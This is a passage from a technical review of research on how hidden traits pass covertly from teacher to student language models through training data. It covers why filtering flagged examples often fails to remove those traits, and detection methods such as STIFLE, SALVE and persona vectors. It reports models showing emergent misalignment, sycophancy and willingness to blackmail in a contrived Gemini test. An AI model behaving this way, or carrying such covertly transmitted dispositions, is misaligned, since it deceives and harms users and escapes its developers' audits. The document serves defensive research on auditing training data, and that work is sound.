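| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| 20% removed at random | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
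| 20% removed by a language-model judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| SafeTulu | **37.0%** | **30.3%** | **41.3%** | **7.0%** |

SafeTulu also gave the lowest success rates for an attack spread over several turns of conversation, and general ability changed little. But the comparison with the judge is less impressive than it looks. The judge rated safety from 0 to 5, and a random draw broke ties at the cutoff. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven very different collections of mathematics, code and other tasks. Such similar rates suggest that it gave most of those examples the same harmless rating and that the ones removed were chosen at random.

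Results for smaller cuts support this interpretation. When each method removed only 10% of the data, the attack succeeded against Llama-3.2-1B 33.7% of the time with gradient filtering and 35.0% with the judge, a difference within the margin of error. At 20%, gradient filtering lowered the rate further, while judge filtering raised it above the unfiltered rate. At 40%, both methods did worse than no filtering. The gradients therefore helped mainly by identifying more data worth removing after the judge had no visible faults left to flag.

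Gradient filtering removed some examples that look harmless, including simple coding tasks, arithmetic word problems and a reply to "hi". In one collection of mathematics solutions, it removed examples with Python errors at 1.71 times the average rate. Reddy and colleagues stress that these patterns are only correlations, and they have not tested whether such examples weaken safety.

Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes a related experiment on a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. The behaviour emerged when developers trained OLMo 2 models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The researchers ranked the pairs, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, and trained again. Paulo and colleagues cite this work as evidence that filtering realistic datasets can reduce misalignment.

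SafeTulu shows that gradients from an untrained model can sometimes identify useful data to remove, even though they failed on insecure code. Reddy and colleagues think the link between insecure code and unrelated malice is less direct, so it depends more on the model and how far it has been trained. The Tulu scores worked across three model families, which suggests they reflect something the models share. Covert transfer through number lists is strongest between models with the same starting weights, so it is probably closer to the insecure-code case, where the gradients failed.

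## Why removing high-scoring examples can leave a trait in place

The fourth premise of a screen is that removing the flagged outputs stops the transfer. Even a perfect ranking doesn't guarantee this. If any large enough part of the data can produce a trait, each example makes little difference on its own, and the examples left after filtering still produce the trait.

### When part of the data is enough

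In the earlier example, a student trained on n equally useful sequences names the owl 60% × (1 − e^(−n/2,000)) of the time, or 59.6% with 10,000 sequences. If the sequences instead differ in strength, n can stand for their total strength, still 10,000. If the top tenth are three times as strong as the average, removing them all cuts the total strength by 30% but lowers the owl rate only to 58.2%. Removing a random tenth lowers it to 59.3%, and ordinary variation between training runs would easily hide the difference. An auditor would have to remove 86% of the total strength to halve the rate.

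Adding up the scores of single examples misses this redundancy. *Most Influential Subset Selection*, a 2024 paper on finding the groups that matter most, criticizes this approach for ignoring interactions among examples. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, derive a correction. Let f be the loss on an answer that shows the trait, so that a successful removal raises f. Let u be the sum, over the removed examples, of each one's gradient multiplied by the inverse curvature, and let N be the number of training examples. Then

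change in f ≈ (1/N) ∇f·u + (1/2N²) uᵀH_f u

where H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of f. The first term is the usual sum of individual scores. The second has a contribution from every pair of removed examples, which is positive when the two affect f in similar ways. For m near-copies, the first term grows in proportion to m and the second in proportion to m². Removing a few copies therefore does little, and removing many does more than their individual scores predict. On models ranging from logistic regression to a small image network, the corrected estimate matched the results of retraining substantially better than the plain sum did.

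A defender who followed this estimate would remove whole clusters of similar examples instead of the highest-scoring examples from many clusters. In subliminal learning, however, one teacher wrote all the outputs, so the entire dataset could be a single cluster.

Liu and colleagues' experiments with ranked groups of number sequences come closest to testing whether a covertly transferred trait survives this kind of removal. In Qwen, training on any of the six groups except the lowest produced malicious answers, so deleting the top group would have left four others that could each produce the trait. The owl preference came almost entirely from the top two groups, so deleting those, a third of the data, might have been enough to remove it.

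### Removing data from OLMo 3

In 2026, Rosser and Lee tested whether filtering could remove behaviours that a model acquires in ordinary fine-tuning. They started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning focused on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. They fine-tuned it with rank-64 LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the published model's fine-tuning data.

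They chose seven behaviours that were stronger after fine-tuning: using bold text, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's views, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers to 100 questions for each. Rosser and Lee then ranked the training examples for each behaviour in four ways:

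- **EK-FAC** estimated each example's influence on the behaviour.
- **A probe**, which is a simple classifier, scored the model's internal activity on the example. Rosser and Lee trained it on sample answers that strongly showed or avoided the behaviour.
- **An activation score** measured whether fine-tuning had shifted the model's activity on the example in the same direction as on questions that elicit the behaviour.
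- **A model judge**, Gemini 3 Flash, read the example and rated how much it might encourage the behaviour, even indirectly.

For every behaviour except refusal, removing the top 10% or 25% of each ranking and retraining from the mid-trained model mostly failed to beat removing the same number of examples at random.

The result for "your feelings are valid" is especially surprising. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data by any of the methods did not make the model use the phrase less. The probe seemed to succeed with ethical frameworks, but the resulting student had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored like the mid-trained model on the other behaviours too. Rosser and Lee also used the judge to remove progressively more of the data behind both-sides answers, but the behaviour declined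 no faster than when they removed examples at random.

Students trained on only coding problems or only reasoning problems still showed every behaviour except refusal, although bold text and validation of feelings were weaker. Refusal came back when the coding data also included the examples ranked highest for it, so refusal does depend on examples that a filter can find. By contrast, stripping every bold marker from the training text did not reduce the share of answers that used bold.

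These failures could mean that the rankings were poor or that the remaining data was enough to transfer the trait. To find out which, Rosser and Lee tried the same methods on a mixture in which the cause was known. It contained 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which produce emergent misalignment, and 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method removed half of the mixture.

| Method | Risky examples removed | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
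|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation score | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.0% |

The judge and the probe work when a distinct group of examples is responsible, so their failure on the broad behaviours is good evidence that the remaining data was enough to produce them. EK-FAC's failure is harder to interpret because it hardly worked on the mixture either. With about 800 answers per model, EK-FAC's 1.8-point advantage over random removal is about one standard error. It also removed more of the risky examples than the activation score did, yet left twice as much misalignment, so it may have missed the most damaging ones. Paulo and colleagues had more success with EK-FAC on bad advice.

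The mixture also shows redundancy at work. Random removal took away half of the risky advice, but about three quarters of the misalignment remained.

### Limits of the shortened training run

Rosser and Lee used LoRA and a small sample to save compute. Their student gave usable assistant answers 49% of the time, compared with 14.5% before fine-tuning and 98% for the published model. Some of the measured increase in each behaviour therefore comes from the student learning to answer at all. Almost any assistant data would produce that part of the increase, so filtering for one behaviour could not remove it.

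Rosser and Lee checked for this by starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," which made it act more like an assistant without further training. For some behaviours, this closed the whole gap with the fine-tuned model. A considerable gap remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, so fine-tuning probably taught those three. Filtering failed on two of them, so the shortcut does not explain away the main finding.

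LoRA may also make traits harder to remove. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with number sequences, students trained with low-rank LoRA needed far less data to acquire a preference than fully fine-tuned students. All of Rosser and Lee's students used LoRA, so filtering might work better with full fine-tuning.

How well filtering works also depends on the starting model. When Rosser and Lee repeated two of the tests from a version of OLMo that had not gone through mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. That version needed four times as much training to behave like an assistant.

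In the comments on the post, one reader called its title mildly misleading, and one of the authors agreed that the results do not apply to filtering pretraining data. The result for bold text is less secure than the others because another reader questioned it after a quick attempt to reproduce it with Claude's help. There, stripping bold from the right examples did reduce its use, and the mid-trained model already used bold 69% of the time, compared with 29% in the original test. The reader warned that the replication could be wrong and that different questions might explain the gap.

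### Changing the teacher instead of dropping prompts

Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who supervised Rosser and Lee's project, studied a similar failure in Gemini in their June 2026 post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* had already reported that Gemini models that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) scored much like the finished models on a range of safety tests. This finding made fine-tuning data an obvious place to intervene.

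Engels and Nanda examined three traits that Gemini models pass on. The first is date confusion, in which a model asked to summarize a document from 2026 doubts that the year is 2026. The second is a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test. The third is negative emotion after a user repeatedly tells the model it is wrong.

In one experiment, the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash was fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training data, with answers from different teacher models. The student showed date confusion and blackmail when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it was trained on the original answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Results with answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 also supported the conclusion that the teacher influences these traits, because a student's scores tended to follow its teacher's. Negative emotion depended little on the teacher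 and more on the prompts.

Next, they looked for smaller groups of prompts that might be responsible. For date confusion, they selected 734 prompts for which either teacher's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they selected 540 for which either answer involved roleplay. Both groups gave the same pattern:

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Original OLMo answers | Present |
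| Original OLMo answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini's answers | Present, almost unchanged |

This is a strong test of the fourth premise. It doesn't test attribution scores, because Engels and Nanda chose the groups by guesswork and had a model label the prompts. But changing the answers on these prompts removed the trait, so an attribution method could reasonably have ranked them first, and an auditor who deleted them would have barely reduced the trait.

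The difference arises because deleting examples only removes evidence for a trait, while swapping answers also adds evidence against it. Suppose a student becomes confused about dates when the total push towards confusion exceeds 2,000. Gemini's answers push by 3 on each of 700 date-related prompts and by 0.3 on each of 9,300 others, for a total of 4,890. Deleting the 700 prompts leaves 2,790, so the trait stays. If the other teacher's answers, which accept the date, push by −2 on each of those 700 prompts and by 0 elsewhere, swapping them in for the 700 lowers the total to 1,390 and the trait disappears. Gemini's answers on the 700 prompts contribute 2,100, just enough to produce the trait on their own.

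Deleting examples tests whether the student would acquire the trait without them, while swapping their answers tests whether those answers can determine if the student acquires it. Engels and Nanda point out that attribution methods usually estimate the effect of removing a small amount of data, which is a poor fit for a trait that any large enough part of the data can produce. Swapping also keeps the prompts and the amount of data the same, so the student doesn't learn from a smaller or narrower dataset.

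Luo and colleagues found the same contrast in their study of unanswerable questions. Deleting or reweighting the examples that EK-FAC selected had no reliable effect, but rewriting their responses moved the behaviour in either direction, and the change lasted through training. Rewriting worked even on the examples at the end of the ranking that supposedly discouraged declining to answer. The scores identified examples where a new response would have a large effect, although influence functions do not estimate that effect.

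A screen could use this by replacing flagged outputs with another model's answers to the same prompts. With number lists, the replacements would contain no visible evidence against a preference for owls, but lists from the untouched base model could still help because they would pull the student back towards that model once it started to drift. Neither team tested this on number lists.

Swapping is also risky when a trait has many causes. Almost every swap that Engels and Nanda tried affected blackmail. Adding Gemini's answers to 89 safety prompts increased it, even though they made up less than 1% of an otherwise clean mixture. Replacing one group of answers might therefore leave others that can produce the same trait.

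### A faint signal or an existing persona

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for why filtering fails. A faint signal for the trait may be spread across all the data, as in subliminal learning. Or the model may have already learned to imitate a consistent character, called an assistant persona, that many kinds of examples may elicit. They favour the second explanation for OLMo, whose mid-training data included Tulu 3, an earlier dataset that the developers reused to build the fine-tuning data.

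Results from the students trained only on coding problems fit both explanations. Other models wrote the coding answers, which could carry faint traces of every behaviour or merely teach the student to act as an assistant.

Changing the teacher while keeping the prompts is a better test. If any assistant data evoked the same persona, the choice of teacher would not matter, but it did for date confusion and blackmail. A weaker version of the persona explanation is still possible, in which the student infers from Gemini's answers what kind of assistant would write them and then adopts that assistant's other habits. Engels and Nanda doubt that a single "Gemini-ness" controls all three traits, because the traits responded differently to the same changes. They also consider a more ordinary explanation, that the filter misses mild versions of a trait and the student generalizes from them.

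*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that personas matter. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, to compare models fine-tuned on good and bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation. Artificially strengthening one such feature in a well-behaved Gemma model produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Strengthening random features had almost no effect. In some misaligned models, steering against a feature reduced the rate of misaligned answers to about 1%.

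A model can already contain a harmful disposition that a small change brings out. In that case, many different sets of examples could make that change, and removing one set would not prevent it.

However, finding text related to the persona does not identify those sets. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on instructions and responses that a language model had written from the same material clearly changed behaviour, even in other models. The form of the response or the model's phrasing must contribute something that the topic alone does not.

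Engels and Nanda argue that their results count against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash start from different weights. The different weights rule out only the strict form of the effect, which Cloud and colleagues' theorem covers. Traits also pass between different base models, especially when the training data is ordinary text. Such transfer could be easier between two models from the same developer, because they may share much of their training data.

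The other argument is that students did not simply copy their teachers, since they showed less date confusion but more blackmail. This is also weak evidence, because the amount of subliminal transfer varies greatly with the prompts and training settings.

The decisive prompts were visibly connected to the traits, which is a better reason to doubt that the signal was purely covert. Answers that mention dates can teach a student to doubt dates, and Engels and Nanda think a habit of roleplay leads to blackmail in the contrived test. But the traits persisted when the researchers dropped those prompts, and nobody knows what in the remaining data transmitted them.

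The two explanations can also be combined. Commenting on Rosser and Lee's post, a researcher who had seen another hidden preference survive heavy filtering suggested that the features that evoke a persona are scattered through the text in ways no reader can interpret. One of the authors thought subtle meaning was more likely, and guessed that an expert on Catholicism could find a slight lean in every document from a pro-Catholic teacher. Subtle meaning is much less plausible in number lists. But Blank and colleagues found that only meaningful steering vectors noticeably changed students' behaviour, which fits a signal spread across the data that pushes the student towards a disposition it can already express.

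### A case where filtering worked

Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed much of a harmful behaviour by filtering training data. OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests before preference training but complied with them afterwards if they included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The preference data contained about 378,000 pairs of accepted and rejected responses.

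The researchers measured the difference in the model's internal activity between harmful answers and refusals to the same 150 prompts, and averaged it across the prompts. They then calculated the same kind of difference between the accepted and rejected responses in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the average. Both calculations used the model from before preference training, although the trained model generated the harmful answers.

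| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all data from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

Removing 8% of the data was enough for a large effect. When that much was removed, the probe worked better than a language-model judge or a version of LESS, though both beat the probe when the least data was removed. Swapping responses worked better than removing the pairs, as it did with Gemini's answers, but it slightly lowered the model's score on math problems.

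Preference data probably made filtering easier in this case, because it contained examples that pushed in opposite directions. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused, while in the lowest-ranked pairs the accepted response refused. Removing the highest-ranked pairs leaves the lowest-ranked ones to push the model back towards refusal. Number lists from a single teacher with a trait contain no such opposing group, because on average they all push towards the trait.

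The model refused these requests before preference training, so it could fall back on refusal once the harmful pairs were removed. In Rosser and Lee's tests, OLMo 3 may instead have fallen back on an assistant persona that already included the behaviours. Refusal was the only behaviour Rosser and Lee could filter, and Goodfire's test also concerned refusal.

Later work by Goodfire researchers supports the idea that what a model has already learned matters. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) removed examples of a strange genre of fan fiction from Dolci, a newer preference dataset, but preference training still made the model somewhat more inclined to write it. The earlier fine-tuning data contained a much larger group of similar examples. Sycophancy was also high before preference training, and the researchers' attempts to reduce it only brought it back to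 about that level.

How well filtering works also depends on how concentrated the behaviour is. Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in Llama-3.1-8B by altering 5% of its training data. For broad traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence, filtering out individual tokens was less reliable than changing the reward or the model's internal activity during training. Token filtering was among the best methods for formatting habits such as bold text and emojis, which occupy a few identifiable tokens.

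Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that removing faulty examples restored refusals, but that the company's methods only partly reduced invented web links and excessive praise for nonsensical physics questions, even after the researchers had found relevant examples. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that these narrow habits are tied to broader ones that the model still learns from the rest of the data.

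The largest reduction in Goodfire's OLMo 2 experiment came from removing everything that four of the source models had written. A developer with 20 teachers can do that and keep most of the data, but one distilling from a single teacher would have to discard the whole dataset.

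## Screening for a trait nobody has named

The fifth assumption behind a screen is that the auditor can name the trait, because influence functions, TracIn and gradient similarity all need a query. Coverage needs no query, but it cannot pick out individual outputs.

### Asking about the wrong animal

Suppose a teacher model prefers owls and the auditor screens for a preference for dolphins. The auditor can still take the dot product of each number list's gradient with the dolphin query, rank all the lists, and delete the top tenth. Nothing in the ranking shows that they screened for the wrong trait. For the owl preference, the deleted lists are close to a random tenth, unless the dolphin and owl gradients overlap.

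The total for the dataset can also be misleading. Long and Paulo's elephant query subtracted the average for 16 other animals, and an auditor could do the same here. If training raises the log-probability of "owl" by 3 relative to every other animal, an accurate owl query gives +3. An accurate dolphin query, with the owl among its 16 comparison animals, gives −3/16, or about −0.19. From the dolphin query, the auditor would correctly learn that the data makes students slightly less likely to choose dolphins, but not that it makes them more likely to choose owls.

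A high score means that the data could strengthen the trait in the query, whether or not the teacher has that trait. For example, Liu and colleagues' owl prompt found such data in lists from a cat-loving teacher.

A nearly correct guess at the trait may do no better than a wild one. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that adding random noise to the starting weights shared by teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. The researchers infer that the number pattern associated with an animal depends more on accidental features of the weights than on learned associations. If so, number lists from a tiger-loving teacher need not resemble those from a lion-loving one, and a query about lions might be no better than a query about dolphins at finding a preference for tigers.

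### When the student acquires a related trait

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested how much related traits have in common. They gave each teacher one of 30 traits from a category such as colours, cities or animals, and trained a student on its outputs. They then measured the change in all 30 possible answers:

gain(z, z′) = average over questions of log [P(z′ | student) / P(z′ | starting model)]

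Here z is the teacher's trait and z′ is any answer in the category. Most studies of subliminal learning report only the case where z′ = z.

A teacher that loves emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than the probability of "emerald". When the teacher loved vermilion, the student's log-probability of "red" ended 10.89 above a control student's, "scarlet" 6.21 above, and "vermilion" only 0.16 above. The sweep covered 30 combinations of model, category, data type and training method, with 30 teachers in each. In 678 of these 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 508, a trait from the same group, such as another shade of red, gained more. The findings persisted when Zhao and Zhong compared final probabilities instead of gains, which matters because a rare answer can gain a lot without becoming common.

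Gains were larger within groups than between them in all 30 combinations. Related prompts must therefore leave related traces in the data, at least on average. This counts against the idea that a teacher's trait is scrambled until it is unrecognizable. Noise in the weights could still affect which numbers carry the signal.

This is a problem for an auditor who knows the teacher's trait. A query for "vermilion" could correctly predict that the word's probability would rise by about 17%, while the probability of "red" rose by a factor of more than 50,000. Subtracting the average for other colours would make the result worse, because that average would include red and scarlet, and the score would probably turn negative. A query for the combined probability of all the reds would be safer.

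Zhao and Zhong also tested a way to choose which related answers to include. They recorded how the trait prompt changed the teacher's internal activity, added 0.3 times that change to the untrained student, and measured which answers became more likely. Across twelve settings with Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between these shifts and the gains after training ranged from 0.35 to 0.81. The test requires the trait prompt, so it can add related answers to a query only after someone has guessed the trait.

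Differences between traits took time to develop. The starting model chose blue 88.5% of the time, and by step 43 the log-probability of "blue" had fallen for 29 of the 30 colour teachers. Most students had changed in much the same way by then. By step 471 their changes were far more varied, and the correlation with the activity test had risen from 0.15 to 0.74. A score that reflects only the first few steps may therefore measure mainly the effect of training on any list of numbers. Subtracting the score of an unbiased teacher's lists would remove some of this shared effect.

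A student may pick up the subject of its teacher's trait without the teacher's attitude to it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh et al., 2026) compared number lists from teachers told to love something with lists from teachers told to hate it. Students of the cat-hating teacher named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of the cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. Two of the three students of the cat-hating teacher almost never named a cat as an animal they hated, so a query about hating cats would have missed them. When the subject was owls or the colour crimson, students of the hating teachers rarely named it as a favourite, although its log-probability still rose.

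### Lists of feared traits

An auditor who doesn't know which trait to look for can test for many. The queries might cover sycophancy, deception, power-seeking, and attitudes toward a few hundred brands and politicians. The auditor has to supply a set of sample answers for each one, and the method can detect only the traits included in the test.

Long lists of queries also produce false alarms. If each query's threshold flags 5% of clean datasets, 200 queries will raise about 10 alarms on a clean dataset. The auditor then needs a second test to decide which alarms are real.

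*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) tried to remove the list. The method takes the gradient of every training example, rescales it with EK-FAC, and looks for a set of shared directions, called atoms, that can be combined a few at a time to approximate each gradient. Examples that use the same atom push the weights in a similar way. On 5,000 ordinary instructions and a fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, the method produced 500 atoms. Only 43 of them grouped examples whose original gradients had an average cosine similarity above 0.1, and the clearest of these corresponded to tasks such as short factual questions, grammar correction and arithmetic.

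The atoms controlled behaviour. Moving the weights along one of them raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%. But Rosser notes that they capture types of task, not fine-grained preferences. Number lists from one teacher are all the same task, and nearly all of them may carry the trait, so the method might have no cluster to separate.

### Persona vectors and the average of a dataset

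Persona vectors need less preparation than queries built from graded answers. Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced them in 2025, start from a description of a trait, such as "sycophantic". They have a model answer questions under prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, then take the difference in average internal activity between the two sets of answers. To screen training data, they use projection difference, the gradient-free score that Kowal and colleagues later compared with Concept Influence.

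An auditor could build a library of such vectors before training any student. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors extracted early in pretraining still steer the finished model, so a library might remain useful across several versions of the model. But the library would contain only traits that someone had thought to describe. Like the vector filter, projection would probably fail on number lists because it measures only internal activity.

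Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, instead use the data to change the model's activity and then observe what it says. They run the untrained model on the training examples, record its internal activity at the last token of each, and average the results. They then add a multiple of this average to the model's activity at every layer while it answers a test question:

new activity = activity on the question + α × average activity on the data

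The forecast is the share of answers that name the target. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B and four datasets that had passed filters for keywords and meaning.

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

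The method got the direction right for three of the four, but it gave no indication that Reagan would take over almost completely, and it was badly wrong about New York. These figures also overstate how well the method would work in an audit, because Wang and colleagues chose the best result over a range of values of α, whereas an auditor would have to choose α without knowing which value worked best. At α = 3 or above, the model could produce repetitive nonsense.

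For this test, an auditor needs a question on the right topic, such as "Who is your favourite leader?", but doesn't need to know the answer. The auditor could therefore look for any name that becomes unexpectedly common. The test applies only to whole datasets, and Wang and colleagues left scoring individual examples to later work. They also used data made up entirely of biased examples, and expect mixed datasets to be harder.

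### STIFLE: what several students have in common

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for the trait in trained students. Their method, STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles), relies on a difference between traits and skills. A teacher that loves owls may leave a similar trace in everything it writes, whereas numbers, code and summaries each teach different skills. The method has four steps:

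1. The teacher writes m datasets, each for a different task.
2. The auditor fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each one and records its weight update Δⱼ, the final weights minus the starting weights.
3. The auditor calculates the average update Δ̄ and the scatter matrix S, the average of (Δⱼ − Δ̄)(Δⱼ − Δ̄)ᵀ, which describes how the updates vary around it.
4. The estimated trait direction is û = S⁻¹Δ̄, rescaled to length 1.

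For example, suppose four students move by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along a trait direction and by 2, 2, 8 and 8 along a perpendicular skill direction. The averages are 1 and 5, so the average update points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 9. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill, so the estimate now points almost entirely towards the trait.

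S has about 20 million rows in the experiments, one for each trainable weight, but it is built from only a few updates. An algebraic identity reduces the calculation to inverting a matrix with one row per dataset.

Egan and colleagues prove that the method works under three assumptions. First, the trait must appear in every update with the same sign and vary much less, relative to its average, than any shared skill. Second, the trait's strength must not correlate with the strength of any skill across the datasets. Third, the parts of the updates specific to one task must cancel in the average. For each direction, ρ is the variance divided by the squared average. If ρ is at most ρ₁ for the trait and at least ρ₂ for every shared skill, the share of û's squared length that is orthogonal to the trait is at most (ρ₁/ρ₂)², plus a small error. The proof covers the case in which the shared skills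 contribute at least as much to the average update as the trait does.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rank-8 LoRA, nine animals and ten tasks. Besides numbers, code and mathematics, the tasks included continuing lists of first names, colours, minerals, chemical elements and musical instruments, answering common-sense questions and summarizing news. To test a student, the researchers calculated û from the other nine tasks and subtracted a chosen amount of it:

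edited weights = base + Δ − α(Δ·û)û

In every plotted case, some value of α between 0 and 1 removed the preference without making the student worse at its task, although performance on code was not measured. A direction estimated from nine students therefore carried over to a tenth trained on a different task, which is good evidence that the direction is connected to the trait.

To name an unknown trait, the auditor increases α well beyond 1 and reads what the model writes. With α between about 5 and 8, the edited students mentioned the animal even when asked for the capital of France. At higher values they wrote gibberish. The students mentioned the animal even though the edit had pushed their weights along û in the opposite direction from the original training. The test may therefore reveal the subject of a trait without showing whether the student is for or against it.

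The method always returns a direction, even if there is no trait. With nine updates and 20 million weights, there is almost always some direction in which all nine students moved by exactly the same amount. Egan and colleagues therefore describe the method as a screening procedure whose output a person must interpret.

They discuss two ways the assumptions can fail. First, a trait might pass through some datasets much more strongly than others. They consider this mostly harmless because students would not reliably inherit the trait, but a student trained on one of the datasets that does transmit it could still inherit it. In their experiments, news summaries passed on a love of whales nearly every time and a love of giraffes not at all. Second, a skill might depend on the trait, so that the two vary together. They think this is unlikely for preferences or misalignment, and recommend varied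 datasets to make it rarer. They have not tested traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as backdoors.

Another difficulty is that the teacher here was the base model with one extra instruction, so the trait was nearly the only thing that set its writing apart. A real teacher also has habits of style, length and reasoning that affect everything it writes. These could be as consistent as any trait, so û might point to a mixture of them.

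Egan and colleagues used û to edit students, not to score training data. But û is a direction in the weights, like a query gradient, so an auditor could try using it as the attribution query and ranking outputs by how strongly each one pushes the weights in that direction. This would not require anyone to name the trait.

### SALVE: recovering the prompt behind the data

SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization) requires neither a trained student nor a suspected trait. It comes from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, in which Hu and colleagues treat the teacher's system prompt as something to recover from its outputs. Suppose the teacher is the base model with a hidden prompt s*. If the base model is given another prompt s, its expected loss on the teacher's responses is

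loss(s) = entropy of the teacher's responses + KL(teacher with s* ‖ base model with s)

The first term does not depend on s, and the second is zero when s is the teacher's own prompt. No other prompt can predict the data better, at least when the data is unlimited and unfiltered. Finding the trait therefore means searching for the prompt that best predicts the numbers.

There are too many possible texts to try, so SALVE begins with a soft prompt, a sequence of 128 trainable vectors that replaces the system prompt's words. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors to lower the loss on the data, while the model's weights stay fixed. The auditor then asks the same model to repeat its system prompt, and the model puts the vectors into words.

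The model often gives a generic reply, such as saying that it is a helpful assistant. SALVE therefore builds the prompt one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it samples 16 continuations of each of the four best prompts so far, measures how well each candidate predicts 256 training examples, and keeps the best four.

Hu and colleagues ran the method five times on each of four sets of 10,000 number lists. The sets came from Qwen2.5-7B teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The table compares the method with other ways of searching for a prompt, and its third column shows how often the model named the animal when given the recovered prompt.

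| Prompt | Recovered prompts that name the animal | Answers that name the animal | Loss on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own | – | 98% | 0.410 |
| Qwen's default | – | 5% | 0.516 |
| SALVE | 18 of 20 | 88% | 0.437 |
| LARGO, an earlier soft-prompt method | 17 of 20 | 80% | 0.445 |
| Seven other search methods | 0 of 20 each | 6–9% | 0.452–0.558 |

SALVE's two failures involved different animals, so running it several times on each dataset would have identified every animal. Some other methods also predicted the numbers better than the default prompt did, but only with gibberish, so a method can predict the data well without producing a readable explanation.

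The researchers also tested preference data selected to transmit sycophancy or misalignment. They gave each recovered prompt to a second language model, which made five guesses about how training might change behaviour, and a third model judged whether any guess was right. For almost all of the five student models, at least one run in three produced a prompt that usually led to a correct guess. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen preference data scored close to zero, so the method seldom indicated these traits where there were none. It did produce spurious details, such as a remark about being judgmental about carbs in one prompt recovered from the sycophancy data.

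SALVE finds traits in the data whether or not a student will acquire them. It recovered the preferred animal from data that barely changed Llama-3 students under the usual LoRA recipe. The same kind of data did transmit the preference when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the vectors that represent input tokens, so these detections were not simply false alarms. A developer who has already chosen a training recipe would still need another test to know whether the student will acquire the trait.

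The method also worked on data from steered teachers and on mixtures with unrelated data. But a single prompt may describe only the most prominent effect of a dataset, so a teacher with several weak traits would be harder to screen. Hu and colleagues also tested only data built to have a hidden effect.

Once SALVE has produced a prompt, the auditor can use it to score individual outputs, for instance with Liu and colleagues' preference gap. The prompt describes the teacher's trait, but the student may acquire a related one, so the auditor should test related traits as well. For example, a student whose teacher prefers vermilion may come to prefer red.

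### Methods that need a trained student

If a trial student already exists, the auditor can search it directly. Madl's scan does this for single-word traits. Amjith and colleagues use a weight lens, which translates a student's LoRA update into the words the update makes more likely. They report that the lens identifies the trait of nearly every student.

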